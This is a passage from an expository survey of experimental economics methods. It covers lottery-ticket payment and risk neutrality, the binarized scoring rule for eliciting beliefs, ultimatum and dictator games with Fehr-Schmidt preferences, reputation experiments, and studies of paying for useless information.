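The second column has only 110 people because it excludes nine who switched back and forth between the safe and the risky option. Only 11 of the 110 (10 percent) were risk neutral in both tasks, not many more than the six or seven expected if the tasks were unrelated. Even the 34 percent is less impressive than it looks, since someone choosing at random from the menu would pick lottery 3 a quarter of the time.

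Oechssler and Sofianos compared these results with eight earlier studies in the same laboratory that had paid subjects in money. In the three that used a menu, 19, 30 and 31 percent of subjects chose the risk-neutral lottery. In the five that used the Holt-Laury list, between 15 and 26 percent did. The menus differed between studies (one had 11 lotteries), but the lists differed only in the size of the payoffs. The 110 people paid in tickets and the 947 paid in money did not differ significantly in the point at which they switched from safe to risky choices (p = 0.33).

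Oechssler and Sofianos concluded that tickets had made things neither better nor worse, and they saw little reason to use them, since tickets also complicate an experiment.

Oliver Kirchkamp joined Oechssler and Sofianos for the published version in 2021, whose conclusion is more cautious. As before, fewer than half of the participants behaved as if risk neutral, and the distribution of choices did not differ significantly from that in standard experiments. But the three economists also fitted a structural model, which estimates the preferences behind people's choices, and found modest evidence that tickets might move people at least slightly towards risk neutrality.

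### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as working. Harrison and colleagues asked whether tickets move people towards risk neutrality, while the main question in Heidelberg was whether people reach it. Both answers can be right. If tickets raised the share of risk-neutral choices from 20 to 30 percent, a large enough experiment would show a significant improvement, but 70 percent of choices would still go against the theory.

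A partial shift toward risk neutrality is enough for an experimenter who wants to make a bias smaller, but not for one who wants to test a bargaining theory that assumes risk neutrality. If the theory predicts wrongly, the remaining risk aversion could still be the cause.

Selten and colleagues compared two groups within one experiment, whereas Oechssler and Sofianos took their money-paid subjects from other studies, run at other times and for other purposes. The 17 percent in the Holt-Laury task came from 110 people, so it has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The comparison could easily have missed a real improvement of five points, especially since the money studies ranged from 15 to 26 percent.

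The task may also matter, because a single choice between two lotteries is much less demanding than ten rows, two tasks and several rolls of the dice. Making many choices may also stop people from reducing compound lotteries. But in the 2013 experiment by Harrison and colleagues, tickets produced a shift even when subjects made several choices, so the number of choices cannot be the whole explanation.

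Mistakes in Heidelberg also cost subjects little. A subject who took the safe option in the fifth row gave up 3.5 tickets, or 17.5 cents at the average value of 5 cents per ticket. But that row had only a one in twenty chance of counting, so the expected cost was less than one cent. This is Harrison's problem of dominance again, since almost any reason to prefer the safe option, even habit, would outweigh the reward for choosing correctly.

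Carelessness alone does not explain the results, however. If subjects had picked their switching points at random, about 36 percent would have looked risk seeking, but only 9 percent did. Small stakes may explain why subjects did not think hard, but something else made them lean towards caution. The stage-by-stage subject and the subject who treats tickets as money would both lean that way.

Berg and colleagues defend tickets on more theoretical grounds. They argue that the procedure relies on only some of the axioms of expected utility theory, so anyone who rejects the procedure must also reject the theory. The logic is sound, but it does not help an experimenter whose subjects violate those axioms. For subjects who distort probabilities, they suggest choosing a conversion rule that cancels the distortion. For example, a person who treats a 50 percent chance as if it were 42 percent would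 get a 50 percent chance of winning for earning 42 tickets. The experimenter would first have to know how people distort probabilities, and would have to measure this for each person if they differ.

### Paying for stated beliefs

Experimenters now use tickets mainly to pay people for saying how likely they think something is. Hossain and Okui (2009) proposed the standard method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. A subject reports a probability, and the experimenter calculates how far off the report was. The subject wins a fixed prize if this error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or pays a penalty.

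Suppose the error is the squared distance from the outcome, and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A report of 30 percent then has an error of 0.7² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The subject's chance of winning is 51 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second, the same as with the tickets in the previous section.

For a subject who believes the event has probability p and reports r, the overall chance of the prize is

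1 − p · (1 − r)² − (1 − p) · r² = 1 − p · (1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. Anyone who wants the prize and treats the two stages as one lottery with the same overall odds therefore does best by reporting p, whatever their attitude to risk.

The published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), includes experiments in which subjects reported probabilities that the experimenters knew. According to Harrison and colleagues' summary, reports were closer to the true probabilities when the scoring rule paid in chances of a prize than when it paid in money.

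Harrison and colleagues found something similar when the true probability was harder to judge. They filled a bingo cage with 100 red and white balls, let subjects watch it spin ten times, covered it, and asked what percentage of the balls were red. Under the same scoring rule, 68 subjects earned up to 50 dollars in cash and another 70 earned tickets for a 50-dollar prize. Both groups watched the same cage at the same time, in four sessions with different mixtures of balls.

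Risk aversion draws reports towards 50, so the money group's reports should have been closer to 50 than the ticket group's. They were, differing from 50 by an average of 14.2 points, compared with 18.7 for the ticket group. The ticket group's reports missed the true percentage by an average of 12.8 points, compared with 15.2 for the money group.

The first difference was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.02), but not in another when all four sessions were included (p = 0.23). In one session the cage held nearly equal numbers of red and white balls, so honest and cautious reports would have looked alike. Without that session, the second test also gave p = 0.02. The evidence favours tickets, although the improvement in accuracy was only 2.4 points.

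In their 2014 study, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues asked 126 subjects to spread 100 tokens over ten ranges, from 0–10 percent red to 91–100 percent, to show how likely they thought each range was. Ordinary levels of risk aversion should barely affect these answers, so theory predicts that tickets and money will give the same results. The average beliefs of the ticket and money groups differed by 2.07 percentage points, which was not significant. Harrison and colleagues take this as support for the procedure. But subjects who ignored the difference between tickets and money would have produced the same result, so the study mainly gives some reassurance that tickets do no harm.

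*Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) reached a much less favourable conclusion. When subjects received clear information about the incentives under the binarized scoring rule, more than 40 percent of reports were false, and only 15 percent of subjects consistently told the truth. Subjects were most truthful when the experimenters withheld numerical information about the incentives. Releasing that information slowly also made reports less truthful, and attempts to correct subjects' misunderstanding helped only somewhat.

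The false reports leaned towards the middle, which Danz and colleagues attribute to a biased view of the incentives. Such a bias is easy to form under this rule. Suppose a subject thinks an event is 30 percent likely but reports 50. If the event happens, the chance of winning is 75 percent instead of 51, a gain of 24 points. If it doesn't, the chance is 75 percent instead of 91, a loss of only 16 points. The false report looks better to a subject who forgets that the loss is more likely than the gain. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is 0.3 · 24 = 7.2 points and the loss is 0.7 · 16 = 11.2, so the false report lowers the subject's overall chance of winning by 4 points.

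Smaller exaggerations cost even less. Reporting 40 instead of 30 lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, from 79 to 78 percent. With a 50-dollar prize, the expected loss is 50 cents.

The published paper, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), turns these findings into two tests that any method of paying for beliefs should pass. Telling people about the incentives should not make their reports less truthful, and people who choose directly among the payments on offer should choose the one that is best according to the theory. The binarized scoring rule failed both tests. In the second, most people did not choose the predicted payment, even though they had no belief to report. Choosing between a 51-or-91 percent chance and a 75-or-75 percent chance is much like choosing from the Heidelberg menu, where most people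 also did not choose the best lottery.

These findings are consistent with the bingo-cage experiment. Harrison and colleagues compared tickets with money under the same scoring rule, while Danz and colleagues compared one rule with and without an explanation of its numbers. Tickets may well work better than money but worse than a procedure that leaves the numbers out.

But leaving out the payment details conflicts with Smith's saliency condition, which requires subjects to understand how their choices determine their reward. If people report honestly only when they do not see the payment schedule, the experimenter is relying on their homegrown willingness to tell the truth rather than on the schedule. That willingness may be weaker when the truth is embarrassing than when the question is about bingo balls.

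Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from the original Pittsburgh experiments and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checks the analysis but does not show whether new subjects would behave the same way. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon collected new data in an online comparison of several methods. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that, in this comparison, methods that should in theory reward honesty, including the binarized scoring rule, did not always give better data than asking people what they thought without paying them for accuracy.

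### Paying the average of many draws

Paying subjects in lottery tickets leaves the risk in place and is meant to make them indifferent to it. An experimenter can instead remove most of the risk by playing out a subject's decision many times and paying the average result.

For the square-root subject from the first section, a single coin toss for 20 dollars or nothing is worth 5 dollars. If the experimenter pays the average of two tosses, the possible payments are 0, 10 and 20 dollars, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the certainty equivalent rises to about 7.30 dollars. With five tosses it is about 9.26 dollars, so the subject prefers the tosses to a sure 9 dollars. With 50 it is about 9.95 dollars, close to a risk-neutral person's value of 10 dollars.

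Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh used this idea in auctions. Each auction had two bidders, with values between 50 and 100. In each of 12 rounds, bidders stated what they would bid at six values, and the computer filled in the bids for the values in between. It then ran 50 auctions with these bids and newly drawn values. One group of 54 subjects earned the profit from a single auction picked at random, while another group of 56 earned the profits from all 50. Both groups saw the results of all 50 auctions, so a difference in feedback could not explain a difference in bids.

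A risk-neutral bidder with a value of 100 should bid 75. Subjects bid 88.5 on average when one auction counted and 83.0 when all 50 did. Across all values, overbidding fell by 40 percent, so Kirchkamp and colleagues attribute about that share of it to risk aversion. The rest presumably has other causes, such as wanting to win or misjudging how rivals bid. At the lowest value, where subjects should bid 50, they bid too little under either payment, and removing risk by paying for all 50 auctions lowered the average further, from 46.1 to 43.8.

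Another 144 subjects took part in second-price auctions, where the best bid does not depend on attitudes to risk. Paying for 50 auctions instead of one had no significant effect on their bids. This makes it less likely that the new payment method changed behaviour in some way unrelated to risk.

Averaging many draws also seems to work for choices between lotteries. Oechssler and Sofianos report that Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh (2019) gave subjects a Holt-Laury task and paid them the average of many draws from the lottery they chose. Most behaved as if risk neutral, compared with only 17 percent of subjects paid in lottery tickets in Heidelberg.

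Averaging requires less of subjects than tickets do. They don't need to combine probabilities from several stages, and they earn money instead of a chance at a prize. With enough draws, a choice between two lotteries is nearly a choice between two sure sums, so experimenters need only assume that people prefer more money to less.

However, the method can only make people act as if they were risk neutral. It cannot give them a chosen degree of risk aversion or risk seeking, as a curved conversion rule is meant to do. It also requires a decision that the experimenter can play out many times. A computer can draw new values for 50 auctions, but an election happens once, so a bet on its result has the same outcome however many times the experimenter counts it.

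## Fairness and concern for others against assigned payoffs

Lottery tickets and averaging deal with risk, but not with a subject's concern for what others get. That concern hardly matters in a market where traders know only their own values and costs. But when two people divide a known sum, each sees the other's share, so Smith's privacy condition fails. Smith notes in his Nobel lecture that standard theory tends to do well in impersonal markets but has a mixed record in exchanges between two people. About half of subjects risk cooperating with an anonymous partner, often successfully.

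### Dividing a sum of money

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982. In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing.

Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and offers come in whole dollars. A responder who wants only money accepts 1 dollar, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this offers 1 dollar and keeps 9. (Offering nothing can also be an equilibrium, since the responder loses nothing by saying yes.)

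The 21 pairs in the 1982 experiment divided up to 10 German marks. The average offer was 37 percent, according to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, and seven proposers offered exactly half. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered half. So experience brought offers slightly closer to the theory, but responders now turned down money in five of the 21 pairs.

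A refusal is fairly easy to interpret, because the responder gives up money by saying no. Offers are more ambiguous. Suppose a proposer dividing 10 dollars believes that responders refuse 2 dollars four times out of ten but always accept 5. Offering 2 dollars then earns the proposer 0.6 · 8 = 4.80 dollars on average, while offering 5 earns 5 dollars, so a proposer who doesn't care about the responder would still do better to split the money evenly.

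In the dictator game, the first player divides the money and the second, unlike the responder in the ultimatum game, cannot reject the split. A first player who wants only money therefore gives nothing. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the two games with and without pay. With pay, the results of the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone could not explain the offers in the ultimatum game. Doubling the money did not change this. Without pay, the results of the ultimatum game did not replicate.

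Dictators do give something, however. In an experiment in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019), dictators divided 10 euros. They gave 1.99 euros on average, and the median gift was 2 euros. At least a quarter gave nothing, and at least a tenth gave 5 euros or more.

An earlier experiment in Amsterdam by Le Lec and Michal Krawczyk found less generosity. Dictators divided ten tokens, each worth a tenth of a prize. In the most familiar version, the prize was 20 euros for each player, and only 11 percent of dictators split the tokens evenly. The median dictator gave nothing in every version. But the gifts do not look like mistakes, because dictators who gave more had not made more errors on the test questions about the rules, and they gave fewer tokens when a token was worth more to themselves and less to the recipient.

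### Weights for envy and guilt

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for such preferences in 1999. For a player who gets x while the other gets y, it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The envy weight α is how much utility, measured in dollars, a player loses for each dollar they are behind, and the guilt weight β is how much they lose for each dollar they are ahead. A player who wants only money has α = β = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is usually larger than β.

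Suppose a responder is offered 2 dollars out of 10. Accepting leaves the responder 6 dollars behind the proposer and is worth 2 − 6α, where α is the responder's envy weight. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder refuses if α is above one third. The same calculation gives the threshold for other offers.

| Offer out of 10 dollars | Value of accepting | Refuses if α is above |
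|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 8α | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 − 6α | 0.333 |
| 3 | 3 − 4α | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 − 2α | 2 |

A dictator's choice depends on the guilt weight, β. Giving away one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which reduces the loss from guilt by 2β. The dictator therefore gives only if β is above one half, and then gives until the split is even. With β = 0.6, keeping all 10 dollars is worth 10 − 6 = 4, giving 2 is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4, and giving 5 is worth 5. With β = 0.4, the same three choices are worth 6, 5.6 and 5, so the dictator keeps everything.

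The formula therefore cannot explain why the median dictator in Le Lec's experiment gave 2 out of 10. It could if each additional dollar of the gap added more guilt than the last. For example, if guilt reduces utility by the square of the gap divided by 24, the best gift is exactly 2 dollars.

People also differ in how they care about others' payoffs. In another experiment in the collection, subjects chose between a fixed division, such as 40 zlotys for themselves and 30 for another person, and a series of alternatives. One series gave the other person 10 zlotys and the subject anything from 0 to 104. The point where a subject switched showed how much the other person's money was worth to them. Le Lec reports that most subjects were glad for the other person to have more, even when they themselves had less than that person. On average, though, subjects appeared to dislike both having more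 and having less than the other person, because the few who were envious or spiteful had strong preferences.

A group can be envious on average even when most of its members are generous. This happens if nine people would each pay 10 cents to give a stranger a dollar and a tenth would pay 2 dollars to take one away. This may be why the formula does better in the ultimatum game than in simple choices between two divisions. A responder has to give up money to hurt the proposer, and the few people willing to do so can have a large effect on the results.

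### Raising the stakes

Economists would normally try to restore dominance by raising the pay. According to the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this won't work, because the envy grows as fast as the pay. If the sum is 1,000 dollars and the offer is 200, accepting is worth 200 − 600α, so the responder still refuses if α is above one third.

Some motives for refusing a low offer no longer lead to refusal when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a responder would pay up to 3 dollars for the satisfaction of refusing an insulting offer, but otherwise wants only money. This responder refuses 2 dollars out of 10 but accepts 20 out of 100. Raising the stakes can therefore distinguish this kind of motive from one that still leads to refusal when more money is at stake.

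For years, raising the stakes in ultimatum games seemed to make little difference. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith, for instance, found no significant change in offers or refusals when they raised the sum from 10 to 100 dollars. An effect on refusals is hard to detect, partly because proposers rarely make low offers and responders rarely refuse higher ones. If one proposer in ten offers a fifth of the sum or less, an experiment with 50 pairs produces only about five such offers, too few to detect anything but a very large change in how often responders refuse them.

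*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) combined much larger sums than earlier experiments with a design that produced many low offers. When the stakes were high, responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage, and refusals approached zero. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a 2015 blog summary of the experiment, reports one refusal in 24 at the highest stakes. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 21 percent, but refusals clearly became less common as the stakes rose.

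*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* describes a similar change in Indonesia, where the sum reached three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage offer, but proposers behaved much as before.

In the experiment by Andersen and colleagues, by contrast, the percentage offered fell as the stakes rose. These offers are weak evidence of natural generosity because the experimenters had nudged proposers towards low offers. Generosity is also hard to infer from offers at any stakes. A selfish proposer will offer less if they expect fewer refusals, but may keep offering a large share when three months' spending is at stake, to avoid the risk of losing it all. The offer then depends on the proposer's attitude to risk, which is again unknown.

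So experimenters can overcome subjects' wish to refuse, but doing so seems to take far more money than an ordinary laboratory budget allows. Within that budget, subjects' concern for fairness fits the Fehr-Schmidt formula more closely. Le Lec found that subjects' concern for others was consistent across the different stakes in the experiment with fixed divisions.

Half the subjects in that experiment were passive recipients, who said what they would have chosen if the decision had been theirs. Their answers didn't affect the payoffs. They showed the same broad types of preference as the subjects whose choices counted, but in some of the choices their average departure from pure self-interest was about twice as large. The generous subjects among them were more generous, and the spiteful ones were less spiteful. People apparently lean towards the nicer choice when they don't have to pay for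 it.

### Expecting other people to be honest

A subject's belief that other subjects might have homegrown motives can spoil an experiment, even if those others don't have them.

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested a theory of how people build reputations. In their eight-period game, one player decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan either repays it or keeps the money. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but the experimenters set a small chance that a borrower earns more by repaying. The lender doesn't know which kind of borrower it is.

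In theory, these few honest borrowers change how all the others behave. Suppose each lender considers only the current loan, gaining 1 dollar if the borrower repays, losing 1 dollar if the borrower doesn't, and getting nothing if no loan is made. The theory then works backwards from the last loan.

In the eighth period, an ordinary borrower no longer has a reason to protect their reputation and keeps the money, so the lender should lend only if the borrower is at least 50 percent likely to be honest.

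In the seventh period, an ordinary borrower can repay just often enough that a repayment raises the lender's belief that the borrower is honest to 50 percent. If that belief starts at 25 percent, half of all loans are repaid, because honest borrowers are 25 percent of all borrowers and half of those who repay. This repayment rate is just high enough to make lending worthwhile. The belief needed for lending halves again with each earlier period.

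| Period | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in honesty needed for a loan | 3.1% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

An ordinary borrower always repays as long as the lender's current belief that the borrower is honest is high enough to secure the next loan. If the experimenters set the chance of an honest borrower at 10 percent, ordinary borrowers always repay through the fourth period, because the fifth loan requires a belief of only 6.25 percent. The sixth loan requires 12.5 percent, so they start to default some of the time in the fifth period.

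After many repetitions, the subjects played roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers repaid later in the game and more often than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would be rational if lenders believed the chance that a borrower would prefer to repay was 17 percentage points higher than the experimenters had set it. They called this added belief a "homemade" prior. In the example above, it would raise the lender's belief from 10 to 27 percent and move the first defaults from the fifth period to the seventh.

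This can happen even if no borrower is honest by nature, because an entirely selfish borrower earns more by repaying for longer when lenders expect some honesty. The experimenters controlled what they paid each borrower but not what lenders believed about the borrower's preferences, and the theory's predictions depend on both.

The explanation is plausible, but Camerer and Weigelt calculated the 17 percent from the same behaviour they used it to explain. A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether the theory still predicts behaviour. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the original payoffs and then changed what borrowers could earn.

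The theory makes the odd prediction that lenders should lend less often when borrowers have less to gain by cheating. Suppose a borrower earns 3 dollars by keeping the money and 1 dollar by repaying. Once defaults have started, the borrower chooses between the two at random, and would have no reason to do so unless both were worth the same. Repaying earns 1 dollar now and a chance to keep the next loan, so the next lender must lend with a probability of two thirds, since 1 + ⅔ · 3 = 3. If keeping the money earns only 2 dollars, the probability falls to one half, since 1 + ½ · 2 = 2.

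Subjects responded systematically to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Ochs and Neral concluded that homemade priors of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could not explain this. The original estimate of 17 percent did not fit Ochs and Neral's data either. Some lenders may well have expected honesty, but an economist who can add an unobserved belief whenever the theory fails needs independent evidence that subjects hold it, such as a successful prediction using the same 17 percent.

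### Paying in chances of a preferred division

In *Can we neutralize social preference in experimental games?*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2015) tried to remove concern for others by changing the reward. They adapted the binary lottery procedure so that points raised a subject's chance of having their preferred division of money carried out. A selfish subject might want all the money and a fair-minded one might want an even split, but both should want as many points as possible.

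The reasoning is the same as for lottery tickets, except that the prize is the subject's preferred division and the fallback is some fixed division. The subject's ranking of the two already reflects any envy or guilt. Suppose a responder who wants an even split is offered 20 points out of 100, and each point adds one percentage point to the chance of getting that split. Accepting gives a 20 percent chance of the even split, and refusing gives none. For a responder who would have refused 2 dollars out of 10 as unfair, fairness is now a reason to accept.

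Krawczyk and Le Lec tried the method in several well-known games, including the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, where people decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Subjects behaved more selfishly in terms of points. Concern for others therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the gap between the selfish prediction and people's usual behavior, but a considerable part remained.

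Some of the remainder may be a concern for fair chances, which the method does not remove. A responder who accepts 20 points may resent that the proposer has an 80 percent chance of getting their way. Le Lec and Krawczyk had seen signs of this in their Amsterdam experiment. In one version, each token gave a 10 percent chance of winning 20 euros, and exactly one of the two players won. Someone who cares only about the final division should keep all ten tokens, because one player gets 20 euros and the other gets nothing however the tokens are split. But the 35 dictators who had shared some money in the ordinary versions gave away 1.34 tokens on average, compared with 2.43 when the tokens stood for guaranteed money.

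When the two players' draws were independent, so that both could win, these dictators gave 1.98 tokens. They evidently cared about both the chances and the result. In the later experiment with fixed divisions, Le Lec estimated a weight of about two thirds on the final result and about one third on expected payoffs, although direct evidence for any concern with expected payoffs was weak.

The method also has the same problems as lottery tickets. For example, a subject who treats points as money may refuse 20 out of 100 for the same reason as before. So the selfish play that Krawczyk and Le Lec produced is stronger evidence for social preferences than the remaining gap is against them.

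Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how much concern for others there is to remove. Cox, Karam and Murphy, in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, found that people cooperated almost as often without a human partner as with one. But Sefton and co-workers estimated each subject's preferences and random errors together, and found that most subjects put a positive weight on the other player's payoff.

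### Giving when taking is possible

A different objection is that dictators' gifts don't reflect a stable preference. In separate experiments published in 2007 and 2008, John List and Nicholas Bardsley let dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, and far fewer dictators gave anything.

No fixed ranking of divisions can explain this, whatever weights it gives to envy and guilt. Suppose a dictator with 10 dollars can give up to 5 and chooses to give 2, which shows that they prefer an 8–2 split to keeping all 10. Now suppose the dictator can also take a dollar that the other player already had. The 8–2 and 10–0 splits are both still available, so the dictator should still give 2 unless they prefer to take the dollar. But someone who gives 2 dollars has shown that they would rather be less far ahead. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a dictator who gives anything has a guilt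 weight of at least one half and would never take.

The likely explanation is that subjects infer from the options what behaviour is appropriate. When a dictator can only give, keeping everything is the meanest choice, and subjects may take an experiment about giving money away as a request to do so. Once taking is possible, keeping one's own 10 dollars is a moderate choice. *Norms Make Preferences Social* develops the related idea that people bring social norms into the laboratory and differ in how much they care about following them. The study measures this sensitivity separately and relates it to how people play dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games.

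Smith also prefers explanations based on norms, especially reciprocity, to ones that add other people's payoffs to the utility function. This is partly because the wording of instructions and the details of procedure affect what people do, which a preference over payoffs does not explain. Smith also complains that once economists attribute a choice to a preference, they stop asking where it came from.

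This objection weakens the case for a fixed taste for equality, and dictator gifts are a poor measure of altruism if they depend so heavily on the list of options. But it does not restore the experimenter's control, because a dictator who could earn money by taking, and instead neither gives nor takes, is still turning down money. The objection also does not easily explain refusals in the ultimatum game, where the responder can accept or reject at every offer and gives up money to choose the less friendly option.

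Motives that depend on the setting are harder for an experimenter to handle than a stable preference. If a subject had a fixed guilt weight of 0.6, the experimenter could measure it once and allow for it in every later game. But if the weight changes when a new option appears, the experimenter has to measure it again in each design, and the options presented in the measurement could also change it.

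## Curiosity, the wish to act and the wish to win

Some preferences that people bring to an experiment have nothing to do with anyone else's payoff. People like to know things and dislike sitting idle, and many enjoy winning or gambling for its own sake. Experimenters can look for such a motive by offering something that earns the subject no money or even costs them some. A subject who understands the payment rule and wants only money should turn it down.

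### Paying for useless information

Information usually helps people earn more, so an experimenter who wants to isolate curiosity has to offer information that has no practical use. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, hid 20 dollars in one of two boxes, A and B, and let students at New York University choose a box. A computer picked one of two urns with equal probability and drew a ball from it, and the letter on the ball determined which box held the money. In one version, the first urn held 100 balls marked A, and the second held 60 marked A and 40 marked B.

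Before choosing a box, students could pay a fee to learn which urn the computer had picked. This information could not help them, because box A was the better choice with either urn. A student who always chose A had a ½ · 100 + ½ · 60 = 80 percent chance of winning. Attitudes to risk didn't matter, because there were only two possible payoffs.

Even so, 18 of 23 students (78 percent) agreed to pay 50 cents. Fewer paid when the fee was higher, and more paid when the urns differed more.

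| A balls in the two urns | Paid 50 cents | Paid 2 dollars | Paid 4 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 51 | 74% | 57% | 26% |
| 100 and 60 | 78% | 43% | 35% |
| 80 and 51 | 65% | 22% | 17% |
| 80 and 60 | 52% | 22% | 13% |
| 60 and 51 | 48% | 22% | not asked |

These prices somewhat overstate what the students gave up. Each student answered 15 such questions and only one counted, so agreeing to a 50-cent fee cost about 3 cents on average, and agreeing to a 4-dollar fee cost about 27 cents.

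Some students might have paid because they had not realised that they would choose A whatever they learned. Eliaz and Schotter therefore had another 21 students say which box they would choose for each urn before deciding whether to pay. With urns of 100 and 60, 11 of them (52 percent) still paid 50 cents, and all 11 had said they would choose A either way. With urns of 100 and 51, the share who paid 50 cents fell from 74 to 43 percent. This was the only significant drop, but groups of just over 20 students are too small to detect any but very large differences. Thinking ahead probably reduced the demand for information, though much of it remained.

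Another 21 students had to choose a box first and could then pay to learn which urn it was. No more than two paid in any situation. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident when they decide, and are not just curious about urns or trying to please the experimenter. One student who had paid described buying "a sense of security". However, the result doesn't rule out confusion, because a student who wrongly thought the information would help in choosing a box would also have no reason to pay after choosing.

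Another version of the experiment gives a rough measure of confusion. It had three urns, with a high, a middle and a low share of A balls, and students could pay to learn whether the computer had picked a particular one. Asking about the middle urn wouldn't help even someone who wanted confidence, because the chance of winning is the same whatever the answer, but five of 32 students paid to ask about it. Most of the students who paid asked about the low urn, apparently to rule out bad news.

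Demand for the information also persisted with practice. When 24 students faced the same 50-cent choice 20 times, they bought the information 40 times in the first five rounds and 34 times in the last five. But half of them never bought it, and the overall purchase rate was 33 percent, less than half the rate among students who saw the choice only once.

In Eliaz and Schotter's formula for the motive, a student with a chance θ of being right has utility θ + v(θ), where v is the pleasure of feeling confident and curves upward. Suppose v(θ) = θ² and the urns hold 100 and 60 A balls. Without the information, θ is 0.8 and v is 0.64. With it, θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, so v averages (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The information therefore adds 0.04 to utility. If winning 20 dollars has a utility of 1, the information is worth about 80 cents to a risk-neutral student.

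Under the same formula, the information is worth only 4 cents when the urns hold 60 and 51, yet 11 of 23 students agreed to pay 50 cents for it. Scaling v up enough to explain those purchases would make the information worth about 15 dollars with urns of 100 and 51, where only 6 students agreed to pay 4 dollars. A different curve might fit better, but some students may have bought the information just because it was cheap.

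### Paying to know sooner

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, removed the decision, so that participants had nothing to feel confident about. In each trial, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chance. During an 18-second wait for the result, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose between two sets of cards. In one, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other, the colours were unrelated to the result.

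The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if the participant won. At the highest price, a participant who chose the informative set gave up an even chance of 20 cents for an even chance of 15, which no attitude to risk can justify. The experimenters had also told participants that their choice of cards could not affect the result.

The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative set 44 percent of the time. It was free in a quarter of the trials. Even if they chose it every time it was free, they must also have chosen it in about a quarter of the trials where it cost money. They gave up 2.9 percent of their available winnings, or roughly 30 cents each over an hour. A second experiment with another 40 people had similar results.

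Participants' demand for information did not change significantly over seven blocks of trials, though it should have fallen if they had bought information only while they were learning the rules. Bennett and colleagues also checked that people paid attention to both sets. In about one trial in ten, a white X appeared on one of the cards, and participants lost a dollar if they failed to press a key in time. They did about equally well with both sets. Boredom may still have played a part, because cards that mean something are more interesting to watch for 18 seconds.

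Bennett and colleagues explain the purchases by a dislike of prolonged uncertainty. A model that includes this dislike fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which people care only about money. The same dislike may also explain why the New York students would not pay once they had chosen a box, since they learned straight away whether they had won and the information could not shorten a wait. In a small follow-up, Eliaz and Schotter found that more people paid when the result was delayed, although the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standards.

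Later experiments used effort and pain instead. Participants in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* had to exert extra effort to learn a lottery's outcome early, after confirming that they understood the information was useless. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of the trials to learn the result of a coin flip early.

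The 2024 paper *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* shows why the price people pay for information should be compared with what they pay when there is nothing to learn. People paid 1.06 cents on average for information about uncertain outcomes, but they also paid 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain. Only the difference, about a third of a cent, clearly reflects a wish to reduce uncertainty. The rest could come from habit, confusion or a liking for the signal itself.

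An experimenter can easily suppress this kind of curiosity by charging more for the information. Raising all the payoffs together may not work, because people may become more curious when more money is at stake. In the experiment with pain, participants sought information more often when the possible rewards were larger or further apart.

### Learning one's own rank

People are also curious about themselves. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2018), in *Performance curiosity*, had groups of five earn money by adding two-digit numbers for eight minutes. Each participant then chose how to divide the group's earnings, and the experimenters applied one member's choice, picked at random. An equal split gave everyone 20 percent, while a split by performance gave 40 percent to the best performer and 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent to the others.

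Participants in the control group learned everyone's score and rank under either split. Participants in another group learned them only under the split by performance, which made that split much more popular. In the first experiment, 70 percent of this group chose it, compared with 39 percent of the control group. In the second, the shares were 76 and 43 percent. Each group had 90 participants. The payment rules were the same in both groups, so confusion about the pay is unlikely to explain the difference.

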